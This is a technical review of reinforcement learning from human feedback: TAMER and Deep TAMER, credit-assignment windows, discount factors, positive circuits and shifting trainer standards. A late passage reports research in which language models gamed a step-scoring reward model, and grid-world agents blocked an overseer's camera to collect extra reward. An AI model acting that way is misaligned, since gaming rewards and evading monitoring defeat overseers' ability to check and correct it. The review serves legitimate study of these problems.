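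Nine people trained agents that used a flat density reaching back four seconds, and eight trained agents that used the gamma distribution from Knox and Stone's work, with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. The flat density gave better results. The paper gives the flat density's lower limit as 0.2 seconds in the method description and 0.28 seconds in the delay study, but the difference is too small to matter here.

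The gamma distribution did badly because it gave nearly all the praise for a strike to whatever the agent was doing after the important decisions. If its parameters are the usual shape and scale, less than 2% of the credit goes to actions more than two seconds old, even if the whole curve starts 0.3 seconds late to allow for reaction time. The flat density gives those actions about 54%.

A four-second window also spreads each signal thinly, over about 75 actions that each get about 1.3% of the credit. Trainers gave a signal roughly every 25 steps, so a typical action fell inside the windows of about three signals. This probably matters little in Bowling, because the agent has only one spin to use once the ball is rolling, and praising it for the other frames does little harm. In a game where every frame matters, a window this wide could make it hard to tell good actions from bad ones.

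The study was small and covered one game. It shows that this gamma distribution peaked at the wrong delay, but not that flat densities are better in general. A gamma distribution with its peak at three seconds might have worked better than both, but Warnell and colleagues didn't try other settings because human feedback is hard to collect in large amounts. Knox and Stone had already named delayed results as a case in which TAMER might need changes.

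### Choosing a window for a new game

The simplest solution is to slow the game down, if that doesn't change how it plays. Peng and colleagues had 60 people train a virtual dog that took a step every half second, every two seconds, or at a speed that depended on how sure it was of its next action. The variable-speed dog needed fewer actions than the fast dog and less time than the slow one, and the differences in training accuracy weren't significant. Trainers also gave the variable-speed dog feedback more often when it moved slowly. One said the slower pace was less stressful because it left time to decide. Still, 73% of the participants with a preference chose a constant speed, mostly because they found that dog easier to predict or control. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mentions the more drastic option of pausing the agent after every action.

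If the game has to run at full speed, 0.2 seconds is a reasonable lower limit for the window. The upper limit depends on what the trainer is waiting for. Knox and colleagues suggested fitting the density to each trainer with a visual search test, but such a test would not have detected the delay in Bowling. A safer method is to record a practice session in the game itself and measure the time between obviously good or bad moves and the key presses that follow.

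Measurement of the feedback delay should start when the trainer can see the action, which may be later than when the computer chose it. The robot Nexi took a moment to speed up after each change of action, so some feedback went to the wrong action. To fix this, Knox, Stone and Breazeal made each turning action last 2.5 seconds and all other actions 1.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to respond to what the robot was visibly doing.

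If the delay is uncertain, a window that is somewhat too wide usually does less harm than one that is too narrow. A wide window weakens the training signal, but the right action still gets some credit. If the window misses that action, it gets no credit, and more feedback only strengthens the wrong predictions. This may explain two findings that seem to conflict. The 2021 survey reports that small changes in the expected timing can have a great impact on performance, whereas the agent in the maze did well with a density that was only roughly right. That agent's three-step window always included the true target.

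If the window is too short or starts too late, the agent should start repeating whatever it did just after the move the trainer praised, and it may abandon a good correction because criticism of the earlier mistake was assigned to the correction. If the window is too wide, the agent's predictions for neighbouring actions become nearly equal and its behaviour barely responds to feedback. A programmer who has saved the times of all the actions and key presses can also refit the model with several windows and check which one best predicts feedback left out of the fitting, without taking more of the trainer's time.

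More recent methods depend less on single key presses. *GUIDE* (2024) collects a continuous rating at every decision step, and *Pref-GUIDE* treats a rating as a judgement of a stretch of play. The exact delay matters less when a rating covers several seconds, but it is then harder to tell which action in those seconds was good. Continuous ratings are still late, because the trainer has to see what happens before reacting to it.

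Trainers sometimes give feedback before the action it is about, which none of these windows cover. If an agent is walking towards a cliff, a sensible trainer objects before it falls, mainly to the next few steps. A density over past delays assigns all of that criticism to steps the agent has already taken. Knox and colleagues expected agents to learn better if they could also use feedback about intended actions, but saw no obvious way to divide the credit between past and future actions.

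## Training from screen images: Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

The Tetris agent started with about twenty features that people had already found useful, such as the number of holes. Most video games have no such list, so the agent has to work from the screen image. Warnell and colleagues built Deep TAMER for this situation and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. Their agent receives the two latest screen images in greyscale, each 160 × 160 pixels, so 51,200 numbers describe each state. It needs two images because one doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

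### Why a weighted sum of pixels fails

A linear model needs a weight for every pixel. For comparison, Warnell and colleagues also trained linear TAMER agents, with a separate set of weights for each of the game's four actions. These agents had 204,800 weights in total, but a trainer gives only about 1,000 feedback signals in a session. A linear model also generalizes poorly. If the ball rolls slightly higher on the screen than it did earlier, it covers different pixels, and feedback on the earlier roll has barely changed the weights for those pixels.

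More feedback wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a weighted sum gives each pixel a fixed effect, whatever the other pixels show. Suppose that only the upper pins or only the lower pins are still standing, and that the ball is rolling along the upper or the lower half of the lane. A trainer approves of leaving the ball alone if it is heading for the standing pins and disapproves if it is going to miss them. Let b be what the ball's pixels add to the prediction and p what the pins' pixels add. Then

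$$(b_{\text{upper}}+p_{\text{upper}})+(b_{\text{lower}}+p_{\text{lower}})=(b_{\text{upper}}+p_{\text{lower}})+(b_{\text{lower}}+p_{\text{upper}})$$

The left side is the sum of the predictions for the two good situations, and the right side is the sum for the two bad ones. Because the sums are equal, no weights can make the predictions positive for both good situations and negative for both bad ones.

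In Tetris, people had dealt with this by choosing features that combined information from several cells, such as the holes feature. A neural network can learn such combinations, but it usually needs far more examples than one trainer can supply.

### Compressing the image beforehand

Deep TAMER therefore does much of its learning before the trainer gives any feedback. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the encoder reduces an image to a short list of numbers and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. Warnell and colleagues collected images from an agent that played at random, then adjusted both networks to make the rebuilt images as close as possible to the originals. Afterwards they kept only the encoder, which turns the 51,200 numbers in each input into 100, and fixed its weights.

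A much smaller network predicts the trainer's feedback from those 100 numbers. It has two layers of 16 units and one output for each action: do nothing, move up, move down and bowl. The agent takes the action with the highest output. When the trainer gives feedback, the network is updated through the output for the action that the agent took. All four outputs share the earlier layers, so the update can also change the predictions for the other three actions.

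If each unit has the usual constant term, the small network has 1,956 weights. The encoder has another 76,035, but the trainer's feedback doesn't change them. The deep model therefore learns less than a hundredth as many weights from the trainer as the linear model does.

A fixed encoder keeps whatever helps to rebuild the picture, which may not be what matters in the game. A ball covers so few pixels that an encoder could lose it and still rebuild most of the image well. Random play may also never produce some of the screens that a skilled player sees. The agents' scores suggest that neither problem was serious in Bowling, but Warnell and colleagues didn't test an agent without the autoencoder or a linear model that used the same 100 numbers.

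Some evidence from Minecraft suggests that compression alone isn't enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained agents to walk to a gold block. They used an autoencoder, trained on 10,000 images of random play, that also reduced each image to 100 numbers. A linear version of COACH using these numbers failed to generalise, and in some episodes it never reached the block. A version with a small neural network reached it consistently after a few episodes, but that version also had a replay buffer and other changes, so the network may not account for the whole difference.

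### Replaying old signals

The original TAMER algorithm learns from each feedback signal once. Deep TAMER permanently stores every signal in a replay buffer, together with all the states and actions in its credit window. It updates the network whenever a new signal arrives, so the trainer's feedback has an immediate effect, and also every ten time steps, using a random sample from the buffer.

In 100 steps, or about five seconds, the agent makes ten updates from the buffer. Trainers give feedback about once every 25 steps, which adds about four more. The agent therefore makes about 14 updates in the time TAMER would have made about four.

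A 15-minute session has 18,000 steps, which gives 1,800 buffer updates and, at the same rate of feedback, 720 updates from new signals. Warnell and colleagues also say that a typical session has around 1,000 signals, or about one every 18 steps. The network therefore gets about 2,500 to 2,800 updates, depending on which signal count is used.

Each update averages over several signals and all the actions in their windows. A window covers about 75 actions, so 1,000 signals produce some 75,000 pairs of an action and a label for training a network with fewer than 2,000 weights. These pairs contain less useful data than their number suggests, because the agent takes only 18,000 actions in the session and most of the labels go to actions that the trainer wasn't judging.

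The buffer could cause problems if the trainer's standards change, because Deep TAMER keeps learning from old feedback, whereas TAMER's update gradually lets it fade. If feedback arrives at a steady rate, more than nine in ten of the signals that the agent draws from the buffer during the last minute of a session were given before that minute.

### The Bowling experiment

Atari Bowling follows the rules of ten-pin bowling, except that the player gets no extra balls after the tenth frame. This lowers the maximum score from 300 to 270.

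Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents, and nine trained linear TAMER agents. Each first played two complete games of Bowling, which familiarised them with the game and gave Warnell and colleagues a score to compare with the agent's. The trainers then practised giving feedback for ten minutes and could ask the experimenter questions. Finally, the experimenter reset the agent, and the trainer taught it from scratch for 15 minutes.

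The linear agents failed to learn a useful policy. The Deep TAMER agents' average score passed the trainers' average after about seven minutes, and by the end it had also passed a professional game tester's score. Warnell and colleagues also ran two autonomous methods for 15 minutes, and neither learned a useful policy. These were Double DQN, a refinement of the deep Q-network, and A3C, which learns from 16 copies of the game at once.

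Other papers give figures for most of these players. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) lists scores for Deep TAMER, Double DQN and the professional tester. The demonstration results come from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), and the random score from *Agent57* (2020).

| Player | Average score | Source of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 23.1 | None |
| Double DQN | 70.5 | The game score, over more than 100 million frames |
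| Pure imitation | 92.6 | Five games played by a person |
| Deep Q-learning from demonstrations | 97.0 | The same five games, then the game score |
| Professional game tester | About 150 | Human play |
| Deep TAMER | About 180 | 15 minutes of feedback |

The person who supplied the demonstrations scored between 89 and 149. The agent trained to imitate them scored little better than the worst demonstration, and further training on the game score barely helped. A Deep TAMER agent doesn't copy its trainer's play, so it can become better than the trainer at a game that is easier to judge than to play.

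It is less clear how many agents outplayed their trainers. Warnell and colleagues write that six of the nine did, but in a figure caption they write that all nine met or exceeded their trainers' scores. Both statements can be true if the other three agents roughly matched their trainers. The agents' scores were also noisy, so the count may depend on when the scores are compared.

Even six out of nine is weak evidence on its own, because six or more agents would outscore their trainers about a quarter of the time if agents and trainers were equally good. The trainers' scores also came from only two games each, played before they had watched nearly half an hour of bowling, and they might have done better afterwards. These factors are less likely to explain the agents' lead over the professional tester. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*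 (2021) adds that such results could depend on the trainers' skill at giving feedback.

The comparison with autonomous methods mainly shows how quickly Deep TAMER learns. Its 15 minutes of training don't include the random play or autoencoder training, but the autonomous agents still did badly after days of training. Newer autonomous methods have caught up, and the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) averaged 262 after 200 million frames.

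### Why Bowling suits the method

Only the release position and the spin affect the score in Bowling. The trainer sees the pins fall and can judge the result without knowing exactly when the agent should have applied the spin. A bad throw also has a limited effect, because the pins are set up again for the next frame.

The game's own score is much less helpful than the trainers' feedback, which came within a few seconds of the important action. According to *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, a turn lasts more than 200 frames and the agent gets its reward only at the end. Xiao and colleagues point out that the reward for a strike arrives even later, with the reward for the next turn. An agent learning only from the score may therefore connect the points for a strike with a poor throw that followed it. A trainer would have less of an advantage in a game that rewards every good move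 immediately.

Warnell and colleagues tested only Atari Bowling and chose the encoder, the number of images and most other settings by intuition. Their results don't show whether those settings would work elsewhere.

### Deep TAMER in other games

The Minecraft results were less favourable. Arumugam and colleagues built their own Deep TAMER agent, which could walk forward, turn left or turn right. It learned to reach the gold block consistently within a few episodes, but it needed many feedback signals before its behaviour changed.

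A second task, walking clockwise around the edge of the room, was harder. The agent often stopped, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. It also got stuck alternating between left and right turns. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to the credit windows, which covered actions from 0.2 to 2 seconds before each feedback signal. The agent took four actions a second, so praise for one turn was easily credited to the opposite turn as well. Such mislabeled actions do little harm in Bowling, but in this task every turn changes the agent's heading.

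These results come from only five trials of the first task and three of the second. The two trainers also co-wrote the paper, which proposed a competing method, and they had set the parameters by informal tuning. The agent might have done better with a narrower window.

In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) ran a much larger test with 50 trainers and three games they had built. They used a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions, in which a second network proposes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Each person trained an agent for five minutes on a simplified Bowling and ten minutes on each of the other games.

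| Game | Agent's task | Result against autonomous agents with equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Set the release point and the steering for each of ten rolls | About 10 points ahead |
| Find Treasure | Reach a treasure in a maze, from random starting positions | Faster learning |
| Hide-and-Seek | Catch an opponent that runs away when it sees the agent | About equal |

These results are for the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests, though Zhang and colleagues report similar conclusions for all 50. They conclude that the method has difficulty with more complex tasks. Ten minutes may have been too short for Hide-and-Seek, where the agent has to keep reacting to a moving opponent. In Find Treasure, the best agents received accurate, immediate feedback from a program and added it to the game's reward. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from the trainers'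 feedback, although the best agents also learned from the game's reward and used a different algorithm.

### Later variants

DQN-TAMER, the agent that Arakawa and colleagues tested in the maze, combines Deep TAMER with a deep Q-network. It chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of estimated action value and predicted feedback:

$$\alpha_q\,\hat Q(s,a)+\alpha_h\,\hat H(s,a)$$

Both weights start at 1, but the agent multiplies α_h, the weight on the trainer's feedback, by 0.9999 after every step. After 10,000 steps α_h has fallen to about 0.37, and eventually the agent follows the game's reward alone. When feedback became rarer, Deep TAMER's performance dropped more than that of the combined agent, which could still use the reward.

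The networks in these experiments had a single hidden layer and took grid coordinates or the contents of neighbouring squares as input, so the results provide little evidence about learning from images. Poole and Lee describe the improvement as slight and doubt that the simulated feedback resembles human feedback, since real trainers tend to be too positive and change their standards.

Arakawa and colleagues tried one version with a real person. A camera filmed the trainer's face while a small robot car drove through a maze, and a neural network classified the trainer's expression. A happy face counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness counted as −1. The classifier was wrong about 15% of the time, but the robot still learned to get through the maze.

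In FRESH, the method from Xiao and colleagues, the trainer watches recordings instead of the live game, in slow motion if necessary, and marks both actions and states as good, bad or "not sure". This removes much of the difficulty of matching late feedback to actions, but the trainer has to spend time reviewing old play.

The feedback model in FRESH has ten sets of output layers, each trained on a different random sample of the feedback. If they disagree too much about a situation, the agent ignores their prediction. Otherwise, if they predict that an action or state is good, the agent adds a small bonus to the game's reward. Xiao and colleagues found that this bonus could make the agent go round in circles early in training, so they added a penalty for screens that hardly changed.

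FRESH averaged 187 in Bowling over five runs, slightly more than Deep TAMER's 180 or so, but FRESH also learned from the game score and trained for much longer. With only one set of output layers, its average fell below the human expert's score. Feedback on actions alone worked almost as well as feedback on both states and actions, but feedback on states alone wasn't enough to teach the agent to play well. In Skiing, a second Atari game with a long-delayed reward, FRESH matched the human expert. It started with 5,000 feedback signals, ten times as many as in Bowling.

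None of these methods lets the trainer point out which part of the screen matters. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system called EXPAND that does. Software outlines the objects on the screen, and the trainer removes the outlines of irrelevant ones. The agent then trains on extra copies of the image with the irrelevant areas blurred, and learns to give each action the same value in every copy.

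EXPAND has no separate model of the trainer's feedback. If the trainer marks an action as good, the update raises its estimated value towards that of the agent's preferred action. If the trainer rejects the preferred action, the update pushes its value below that of the next-best one. With simulated trainers, EXPAND did better than DQN-TAMER in a taxi game and four Atari games. In the driving game Enduro, it took 80,000 steps to score consistently above 60, while DQN-TAMER took 120,000.

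Guan and colleagues also tested the idea with human trainers in Enduro. In 30 minutes, the trainers gave an average of 2,026 signals when they also marked objects and 2,405 when they only judged the actions. Marking objects therefore took little extra time, and the agents that used the marks learned significantly better, although each method had only three runs.

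## Choosing how far ahead the agent should look

The TAMER agents in Tetris and Bowling were myopic, so they treated each prediction of the reward model as a complete evaluation of one action. An agent can instead use a discount factor γ close to 1 and try to collect as much predicted feedback as possible over time.

Looking ahead could save the trainer a lot of work. Suppose a robot has to walk 19 steps to a goal and the trainer rewards only the last step, with +1. A myopic agent gets no help with the first 18 steps, because it predicts zero feedback in every direction. If the agent instead discounts future reward with γ = 0.99 and knows how its moves change its position, the first step towards the goal is worth 0.99¹⁸, or about 0.83, and any detour is worth less, so it can work out the route by itself. But most trainers also give feedback along the way, and this can make a far-sighted agent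 avoid the goal.

### Positive circuits

Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step. The 19-step route is then worth

$$1+0.99+\dots+0.99^{18}=\frac{1-0.99^{19}}{1-0.99}\approx 17.4$$

If reaching the goal ends the episode, the feedback ends too. An agent that walks in circles forever collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so circling is the better choice unless the last step to the goal alone earns more than 100.

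More discriminating feedback can cause the same problem. Say the trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.8 for each step away from it. When the agent is one step from the goal, it can finish and earn +1, or keep stepping back and forth, which is worth (γ − 0.8)/(1 − γ²).

| γ | Value of finishing | Value of stepping back and forth | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | Finish |
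| 0.7 | 1 | −0.20 | Finish |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.55 | Never finish |

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of actions with net positive predicted feedback. At γ = 1, one such loop is enough to keep the agent from the goal, because repeating it forever has infinite value.

Positive circuits are likely because people praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from 27 Tetris trainers and 19 Mountain Car trainers. Praise outweighed criticism for 45 of the 46 trainers, and the two were equal for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than criticism. Similarly, about 70% of the signals from the trainers of Sophie, the simulated cook, were positive.

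### Results in tasks that end at the goal

Most earlier designers had chosen low discount factors, though apparently nobody had noticed the pattern. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, compared the values, some of which they got from the researchers by email. Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie 0.75, whereas agents that learn from a coded reward rarely use less than 0.9. One project, which trained the controller of a prosthetic arm, used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so feedback one second ahead counted for 13% as much as immediate feedback.

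To test the effect of the discount factor γ, Knox and Stone took the reward models from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and had a new agent learn from each model's predictions at 15 values of γ. The agent made 4,000 attempts to climb the hill, each limited to 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Many of these agents played well at first and then suddenly got worse. The failing agents had still learned, since they collected more predicted feedback than the agents that reached the top. Knox and Stone watched five of them at γ = 1, and all five were moving in loops.

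These trainers had taught myopic agents, however, and might have given different feedback to far-sighted ones. A fair test needed an agent that looked ahead during training and adjusted quickly to each key press. Knox and Stone built one called VI-TAMER, which combines TAMER with value iteration, a standard planning method. It works as follows:

1. TAMER divides each key press among recent actions and updates the reward model.
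2. Every 20 milliseconds, value iteration goes through all the states and recalculates the value of each one from the latest reward model:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\Bigl[\hat H(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

3. When it is time to act, the agent takes the action with the highest value of the expression in square brackets.

T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Unlike a TAMER agent, the agent has to know these probabilities in advance. When γ = 0, the second term disappears and VI-TAMER chooses actions exactly as TAMER does. Unlike the Tetris agent, though, this version also updated the reward model when the trainer was silent, treating silence as feedback of zero.

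The test used a simple maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each move lasted 0.8 seconds, long enough for about 40 rounds of value iteration. The agent's behaviour was therefore close to the best possible under its current reward model, so if it avoided the goal, bad planning was probably not the reason.

Knox and Stone recruited trainers online and gave each an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They had usable results from 42 people. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. The higher γ was, the fewer agents reached the goal five times. The results at 0.9 and 1 were significantly worse than those at 0, while the results at 0.7 were not.

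For 35 of the 42 trainers (83%), the reward model contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who mostly criticised, half had created one. Within each group, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than those that did. Some trainers seem to have noticed that praise was counterproductive. Most trainers whose agents used a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more criticism than praise, and one trainer whose agent used 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked.

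Each group had only seven to ten people, so the experiment can't show exactly where between 0 and 0.9 the problem starts. But the Mountain Car results follow the same pattern, which the calculation above explains.

### Sending the agent back to the start

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because it stops receiving praise once it gets there. Knox and Stone removed this incentive to avoid the goal by making the task continuing. To the agent, reaching the goal was then an ordinary move back to the start, so feedback on the next attempt counted towards the value of finishing the current one.

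In the example with +1 and −0.8, finishing is now worth 100 at γ = 0.99, because the agent can earn +1 on every step of every lap. Stepping back and forth is still worth 9.55. Adding a constant c to all the feedback in a continuing task raises the value of every course of action by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), so it can't change which one is best. In a task that ends, the agent receives the constant more times if it takes longer to finish. The trainer still has to give good steps higher feedback than bad ones, because if every step earned +1, circling and finishing would both be worth 100.

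Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with 107 trainers and the continuing version of the maze. This time the agents did about equally well at every γ below 1, and the group at 0.99 had the highest share of agents that reached the goal five times. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* describes this as the first time a far-sighted agent learned successfully from live human feedback. The agents at γ = 1 did worse, as one would expect when the sum of future feedback has no limit.

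If myopic and far-sighted agents learn the route equally well, the advantage of looking ahead should appear when the route changes. Knox and Stone ran two further tests, without a trainer, on the agents that had reached the goal five times.

| Test | Agents at γ = 0.99 | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal from each of ten cells off the best route | 18 of 19 succeeded from all ten | Less successful at lower γ |
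| Reach the goal after a new obstacle blocks the best route | 9 of 19 | 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1, none at 0 or 0.7 |

In both tests the agent had 100 steps. A myopic agent that reaches the obstacle can use only its predictions about nearby moves, which the trainer may never have judged. VI-TAMER can recalculate the values and look for another route to the cells where it predicts praise.

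The blocked-route test is more informative, because the far-sighted agents may have visited more of the ten off-route cells during training. Still, ten of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 failed it, possibly in part because of how the trainers gave feedback. A trainer who gives +1 for each move along a chosen route and −1 for everything else has described the route but not the goal, and a high γ can't recover information missing from the feedback.

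### Where far-sighted learning still fails

VI-TAMER recalculates the value of every state dozens of times between moves. This is easy in a maze with 30 cells but impossible in Tetris, which has 2²⁰⁰ possible boards, so agents in large games mostly update the values of states they could reach soon. Knox and Stone built a version that planned this way, looking up to 40 steps ahead from its current state, and tested it in the same continuing maze at γ = 0.99. The median agent first reached the goal after 250 steps, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

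Praise was again the likely cause. All values started at zero, and because most feedback was positive, the values of cells near the agent rose as it updated them. Cells it had never considered stayed at zero, so it kept returning to familiar cells with higher values. The trainer couldn't correct this by praising moves near the goal, because the agent never got there. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but Knox and Stone warn that too much exploration makes an agent appear to ignore its trainer.

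Making the task continuing helped this agent less. Seven of the nine agents that found the shortest route in the episodic version later strayed from it, compared with four of 11 in the continuing version. This difference could be due to chance. In Mountain Car, where the agent also updated mainly nearby states, the continuing version was better at every γ from 0.3 upwards. The best γ there was 0.7, but it beat γ = 0 by only 8.4 steps per attempt, which was not significant. Results were especially poor above 0.9.

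In another experiment Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was. In a maze without a pit, a trainer of an episodic agent can succeed by criticising every step, since the agent then takes the shortest way to end the episode, but here the shortest way was to fall into the pit. The continuing version of VI-TAMER again did best. In the episodic version, the agent with the weaker planner reached the goal ten times more often than VI-TAMER did. Better planning can make an agent less useful if it is maximising the wrong thing, and Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner did better simply because it was worse at finding the positive circuits.

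### What γ = 0 asks of the trainer

A myopic agent avoids these problems by relying entirely on the trainer to think ahead. The trainer has to judge individual steps and can't just reward success, which Knox and Stone call micromanagement. The reward model then contains a policy but no goal, so the agent has no basis for finding a better strategy than the one the trainer would approve. People still seem to find myopic agents easier to teach, despite the burden of judging each step.

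Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, asked 791 people to train virtual dogs. Each dog stood in a row of four tiles with its home at the right end, and the trainer had to teach it to go right from every tile. The dog always started next to its home, so the trainer first had to teach it to walk away from home and then reverse that lesson. Trainers used a slider to give feedback between −1 and 1 and had 40 steps per dog.

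Most of the dogs used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values. After each step, the new estimate is

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl(h+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

where α is the learning rate. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher who could see the dog's estimates and knew its update rule would teach all these dogs equally fast, in 11 steps on average. Any difference in the results therefore comes from how people teach. The ranges below cover trainers who could preview the effect of their feedback and trainers who couldn't.

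| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| γ = 0, α = 0.9 | 47–51% |
| γ = 0.1, α = 0.9 | About 47% |
| γ = 0.45, α = 0.9 | 35–37% |
| γ = 0.9, α = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| γ = 0, average of all feedback so far | 26–27% |

People were about twice as successful at γ = 0 as at γ = 0.9. When they succeeded, they needed 21 to 25 steps. Seeing a preview of the feedback's effect saved them a step or two but didn't significantly raise the success rate.

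The last row suggests that the learning rate matters about as much as γ. If the trainer rewards a move to the left with +1 three times and then gives −1, the estimate of the dog with α = 0.9 drops from 0.999 to −0.80. The averaging dog's estimate falls only to 0.5 and needs three more punishments to become negative. The evidence is indirect because all four Q-learners had the same learning rate.

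A rate of 0.9 does not necessarily conflict with Knox and Stone's advice to use a step size of 0.01 or less, because the dog stored a separate number for each move on each tile. In a model with shared weights, such a large update would also disrupt the predictions for other situations. The task also favoured quick forgetting, since the trainer had to undo earlier lessons. Chuang and colleagues left out 203 dogs that learned in fewer than 11 steps, which they attributed mostly to luck. This exclusion lowers the success rates and may not have affected all groups equally.

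### Feedback that already looks ahead

The success of γ = 0 fits Knox and Stone's assumption that trainers already consider long-term effects. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) analysed the case where human judgements express the optimal advantage, which is how much an action loses compared with the best one available. The best action in each state then scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no loop can have a positive total, and the agent makes the same choices at any γ. Taking the highest-rated action is already optimal, so planning further ahead is wasted effort.

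A learned model only approximates these scores, and its errors matter more when the agent adds the scores up. If the best actions score slightly above 0, the agent may prefer to repeat a loop, and if they score slightly below 0, it may prefer to end the episode by any available means. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds, using computer-generated comparisons instead of ratings of single actions. In 75 of them, adding up the scores gave different results from taking the highest-scoring action. The total score of the best loop correctly predicted which approach would do better in 73 of those 75.

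They also point out that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences in effect sets γ to 0, because it treats each reply as a separate task even in a long conversation. This is hard to justify if the scores are rewards but makes sense if they are advantages.

Language models have shown a similar weakness when training adds up scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems using a reward model that scored each reasoning step. When training maximised the sum of the scores, the models learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum greatly reduced this. Unlike a circuit in a maze, the text ends, but the sum still rewards extra steps that make no progress.

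Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed short-sightedness as a safety measure in *MONA*. In their method, an overseer rates how useful each action seems for the future, and the agent maximises only the immediate rating. They tested it in a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward, but the short-sighted agent did not. The disadvantage is that a short-sighted agent also won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see its value.

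That test used perfect ratings, which a learned reward model can't supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced them with learned ones. The best agent never blocked the camera to cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original agent. It had trained for 1,536 steps instead of about a million, so the low figure is probably due more to the short training than to the learned ratings.

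### A rule for choosing γ

Knox and Stone recommend that an agent that might have to learn a goal-based task should either be myopic or experience the task as continuing. They favour the myopic option for practical applications. Their recommendations and the later results suggest the following starting points.

| Task | Discount factor |
|---|---|
| Reaching a goal or a failure state ends the episode | 0 |
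| The game ends but has no goal state, as in Tetris | 0, with a trainer who considers long-term effects |
| Few states, known rules, and the agent can treat the goal as a move back to the start | About 0.99, especially if the route may change |
| Continuing task with too many states to update them all | 0; values up to about 0.7 may be worth testing |

The values assume steps of roughly a second. With shorter steps, the same γ makes the agent look less far ahead in real time, so a programmer should first decide how much weight to give feedback one second ahead. At 20 steps a second, that weight is 0.82 with a γ of 0.99 and less than 0.001 with a γ of 0.7. Before raising γ in a small episodic task, the programmer can also search the reward model for positive circuits, as Knox and Stone did.

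## Checking whether the trainer is consistent

A reward model Ĥ(s,a) has no input for the time or for how well the agent has been playing, so it can only be accurate if the trainer gives the same action in the same state roughly the same feedback throughout the session. Suppose a trainer gives a Tetris placement +1 early on and −1 later, once the agent has learned better placements. The best compromise for a fixed model is to predict 0, which matches neither rating.

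Occasional mistakes by the trainer do limited harm because they tend to average out, but changes in the trainer's standards don't average out. There is good evidence that trainers change their standards in response to the agent's behaviour.

### The same step after three different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog. They asked people online to teach it to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the trainer gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels that ranged from a mild electric shock to treats.

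The dog didn't learn, because MacGlashan and colleagues had scripted its three walks. Only the first two differed between groups. On the third, every trainer saw the dog take a detour that avoided the green squares but was longer than the shortest safe route.

| First two walks | Mean feedback on the first step of the third walk | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
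| Alright: the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers in the first group tended to reward a step that the other two groups tended to punish. Earlier evidence was ambiguous. Cobot's users, for example, gave less feedback over time, but they may have been bored. Boredom can't explain why feedback changes from negative to positive.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that trainers' feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual play. This fits the first group well, since a detour is better than walking through the green squares, but it fits the other groups less well. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage of taking it again is 0, yet the average feedback was −18.3. If feedback followed the advantage, the group that had seen good walks should have been the harshest, but its feedback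 was slightly, though not significantly, milder than the second group's. Perhaps the second group had already objected to the detour twice and resented that the dog ignored them. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

### Other reasons for shifting scores

People may also compare an agent with the last one they watched. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, ran six trials with 900 people in total. Each person rated two recordings of Atari games on a scale from 1 to 5. The second always showed a moderately good agent, while the first showed a weak, a moderate or a strong one. In Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, people rated the moderate agent higher if they had just seen a weak one and lower if they had just seen a strong one. Psychologists call this a contrast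 effect and have also found it when people mark student essays.

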